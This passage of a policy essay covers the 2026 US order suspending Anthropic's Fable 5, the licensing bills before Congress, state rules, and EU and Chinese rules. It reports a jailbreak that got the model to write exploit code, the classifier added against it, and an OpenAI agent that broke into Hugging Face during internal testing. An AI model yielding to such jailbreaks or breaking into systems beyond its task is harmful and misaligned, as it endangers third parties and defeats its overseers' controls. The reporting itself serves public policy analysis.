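The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says it gave the same task to eight other models, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran this test itself and had lost its main product because of the Amazon finding, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

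A compute passport would not have revealed this problem. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so their entries for compute and lineage would be almost identical, although only one was meant for the public. To fix the problem, Anthropic added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors the conversation and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

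Adding a classifier doesn't necessarily change the main model's weights, so the fingerprint in the passport may have been the same before and after the repair. A record that supports a deployment licence therefore needs an entry for the safeguards around the model. That entry could be the fingerprint of the serving program, which OPAQUE's standard checks before releasing a key.

### What Anthropic promised

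When the controls ended, Anthropic announced four commitments:

- **Early access.** Government evaluators will be able to test models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and the safeguards on them, before broad release. Anthropic's staff will work alongside them.
- **Information.** Anthropic will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share new safeguards for testing, and send them its threat reports before publication.
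- **Research.** It will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic doesn't describe the four commitments as conditions for lifting the controls, and says they partly reflect work it was already doing. According to Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". If the approval had terms, they are not in either announcement, so other developers can't tell what they would have to do to get the same result. None of the commitments involves reporting training compute, hardware or lineage.

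Anthropic also proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave users abilities they couldn't get from existing tools, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use, or was easy to find. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work. A licence could use such a scale to define which findings reopen it, though the government would need its own testers to score them.

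### The government's reasons

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied it was a response to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and said officials had weighed the danger of letting the model spread. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, carries out such assessments.

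An unnamed official had given the news site Axios a different explanation. The official said the administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to hold back the models and wanted them locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. Both explanations could be true, but the first implies lifting the order once the weak safeguard is repaired, and the second implies lifting it once the government has had time to prepare.

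Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested versions of the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts thought highly of the safeguards that had apparently alarmed officials. Publishing CAISI's assessment would let outsiders judge whether the order was justified.

### The criticism

On the day of the order, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier releases, since no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. But it also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law and based on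 technical facts.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* likewise accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the order the worst version of a licensing regime because officials acted after release, without a formal test or an agreed threshold. Transformer also could not easily tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The Pentagon had banned Anthropic in February.

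A grudge seems less likely to be the whole explanation given how the government treated OpenAI. In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, but said it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". The government made a request to both companies first, if the official who spoke to Axios was right, and gave Anthropic an order after it declined.

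An executive order of 2 June had set up this process as voluntary. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early use. When a congressman asked what would happen if the next company refused, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer can still decline, but it has to consider whether a letter like Anthropic's will follow.

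Members of both parties questioned this approach. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked Commerce to identify its legal authority and explain its plans for future cases. Kessler told the July hearing that letters to individual companies don't need the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications receive. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that these private letters were replacing transparent rules for everyone.

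### Is using a model an export?

Commerce relied on two powers. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence for an item that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for using the second power, but knows of no precedent for using it to restrict every foreigner in the world.

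Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the more basic question of whether remote use of a model is an export. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable 5 users send requests and receive answers without seeing the weights, design or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. It had also classed cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and Mayer Brown cites three of its advisory opinions on remote access to software, the first from 2009.

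Commerce could argue that the risk of distillation makes access to a model equivalent to its release. The essay replies that the rules exempt object code, the form of a program that machines run, even though engineers can work backwards from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make access to a model one. This is a convincing reading of the existing rules, but the case for controlling access is stronger as policy, since companies have already extracted abilities from a leading model through millions of exchanges with it.

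Commerce might have tried other legal routes. It could have claimed that a model's individual answers are controlled technology if they help someone build a controlled item, but the letter named no such items and restricted the models as a whole. The Treasury's sanctions law covers some cloud services, but it protects the free flow of "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The essay concludes that the order's legal basis was "novel and uncertain".

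A court may never settle the question, because Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. There is similar doubt about the November rule on remote access to chips. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control based on the technical features of the models that concern it. Other developers would then know in advance which models needed permission. These features could include a compute figure.

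### The bills before Congress

Congress has not yet passed a law to replace this improvised process. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff introduced one, the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy are circulating a draft of the second, the SAFE AI Act, which they first outlined on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan has revised the third, the FRONTIER Act, which she and Jay Obernolte introduced in July.

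The table also lists the AI Kill Switch Act and a draft bill that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the Act, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* covers the draft.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who examines the model | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Independent verification organisations | The new regulator, by withholding approval |
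| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Internal or external use of an advanced model | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations in the July text, with revenue and spending thresholds | Independent verification organisations | The new regulator |
| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million of computing for training, and $500 million in revenue from the system the year before | The operator reports incidents within 15 days | The Homeland Security Department |
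| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | Independent evaluators, whom the developer may pay | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

Only the MONITOR Act would be a full licensing system, because every covered model would need approval before release. The others let a developer go ahead unless the government intervenes.

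These proposals might have worked very differently in the Fable 5 case. Under the MONITOR Act, Anthropic would have needed permission before 9 June, but the regulator would also have needed the power to reopen its decision, because the government received the jailbreak report only after the release. The Kill Switch Act, read literally, wouldn't have applied, because a model that had been on sale for three days had no revenue from the previous year. Under Anthropic's own draft, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that the jailbreak posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, which would have been difficult if weaker models could do the same thing.

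Anthropic had just lost its best models to a government order, so it had reason to prefer narrow grounds for intervention, and its draft has the narrowest. The draft allows intervention only when the danger comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce, the only agency that could suspend a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

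Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an outline for legislation on 30 November, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He suggested risk assessments before training or internal use, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

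### What the bills would need from a passport

The Kill Switch Act measures training by the cost of the computing at American cloud prices. At $2 per chip-hour, the $100 million threshold corresponds to 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations at 40 per cent utilisation. The hypothetical base model, at 83 million chip-hours, would exceed the threshold. If the price fell to $1, $100 million would buy twice as much computing, about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and the same model would fall below the threshold. Homeland Security would need chip-hours and chip types to apply this test, and a cloud provider could confirm both.

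The SAFE AI Act would make the heaviest demands on compute records. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve, or how fast the inputs to their development grow. If CAISI ruled that each new model could use at most twice as much compute as the last, the developer of the 1.7 × 10^26 model could use up to 3.4 × 10^26 for its successor. CAISI would first have to decide what counts towards the total, including whether to count compute used to generate synthetic data, and someone would have to check the developer's totals.

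The FRONTIER Act uses a compute threshold to decide which developers it covers. Under the July version, as the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) summarises it, an under secretary of commerce would receive registrations and write rules on what counts as a substantial modification of a model. A record of each round of further training would make those rules much easier to apply. The under secretary could also raise the compute threshold, which would keep the law focused on the largest models.

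An older Senate bill, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, applies a compute threshold even earlier. It covers developers that start a training run above 10^26 operations, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. They would have to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill counts publishing the weights as deployment, so a developer couldn't avoid the tests by giving the model away.

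Representative Pramila Jayapal would license companies instead of models. Under her framework, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress and reapproval every ten years. Its high-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. But the framework doesn't define "AI company", and many generations of models could be released between reviews, so most of the protection would have to come from approving individual systems.

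### Penalties, gaps and delays

The Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A system that barely met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day, so either maximum fine would exceed its revenue. A company earning $50 billion a year from its system, or about $137 million a day, could afford to defy the order for some time. The June draft that grew into the FRONTIER Act set a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That penalty is less than 1 per cent of the estimated computing cost of the hypothetical base model.

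Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would probably not have covered that incident. It covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, but the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The SAFE AI Act would come closer to covering such a case, because its evaluators would test models before internal use.

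Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations when the bill passed would take about 2 × 10^25 operations 18 months later.

The outlook for all these bills is uncertain. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Their Senate majority is short of the 60 votes that most bills need there, and both majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. President Trump has resisted measures that might hold the industry back. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets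 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

In the meantime the administration relies mainly on voluntary measures. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord with Trump in September that included internal and external safety audits. The White House's SI Force then gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors. The accord isn't binding, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline, though after June it might fear an export-control letter.

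### The states

Federal law could also weaken existing state rules. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Trahan's revision of 19 November would instead let stronger state laws stand. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, as would a Senate draft described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

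State laws require little of the information a compute passport would contain. Developers in California must determine themselves whether a model has passed the state's compute threshold, but the report they publish at release doesn't have to state the total. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and, for large developers, a summary of their risk assessments. New York's disclosure statement also omits compute. Illinois requires independent audits of safety procedures, which may or may not include a check of the training records.

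CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to signs of a consensus on publishing safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage risk. A regulator can learn from these how a company intends to behave, but can't use them to identify a particular set of weights or trace where it came from.

California may soon go further. In November Governor Gavin Newsom proposed outside oversight of large developers and a state power to order an emergency shutdown if a system posed an imminent danger and its developer couldn't or wouldn't contain it. According to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, he wanted legislators to pass the measures within 30 days, before he left office.

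### The European Union and China

The EU already has the legal power to do much of what Commerce did in June. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 93 lets it ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Under Article 101, a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can therefore read about these powers and penalties in advance.

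The AI Act also calls for more passport entries than the state laws do. Annex XI requires developers to document the model's design and number of parameters, its training data, the computing resources and time used to train it, and its energy consumption. The Commission can request these documents and evaluate the model itself. However, the Act doesn't require anyone outside the company to confirm the compute total, and testing the finished model wouldn't reveal a false total.

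China places conditions on generative AI services offered to the public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. This requirement applies regardless of how much compute was used to train the model, but the measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. Officials review the filing, but it isn't designed to establish how much compute went into training.

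The Chinese system requires an app built on a registered model to display that model's name and registration number. This is a useful piece of lineage because users can see which model the app uses, though not which earlier models that model came from.
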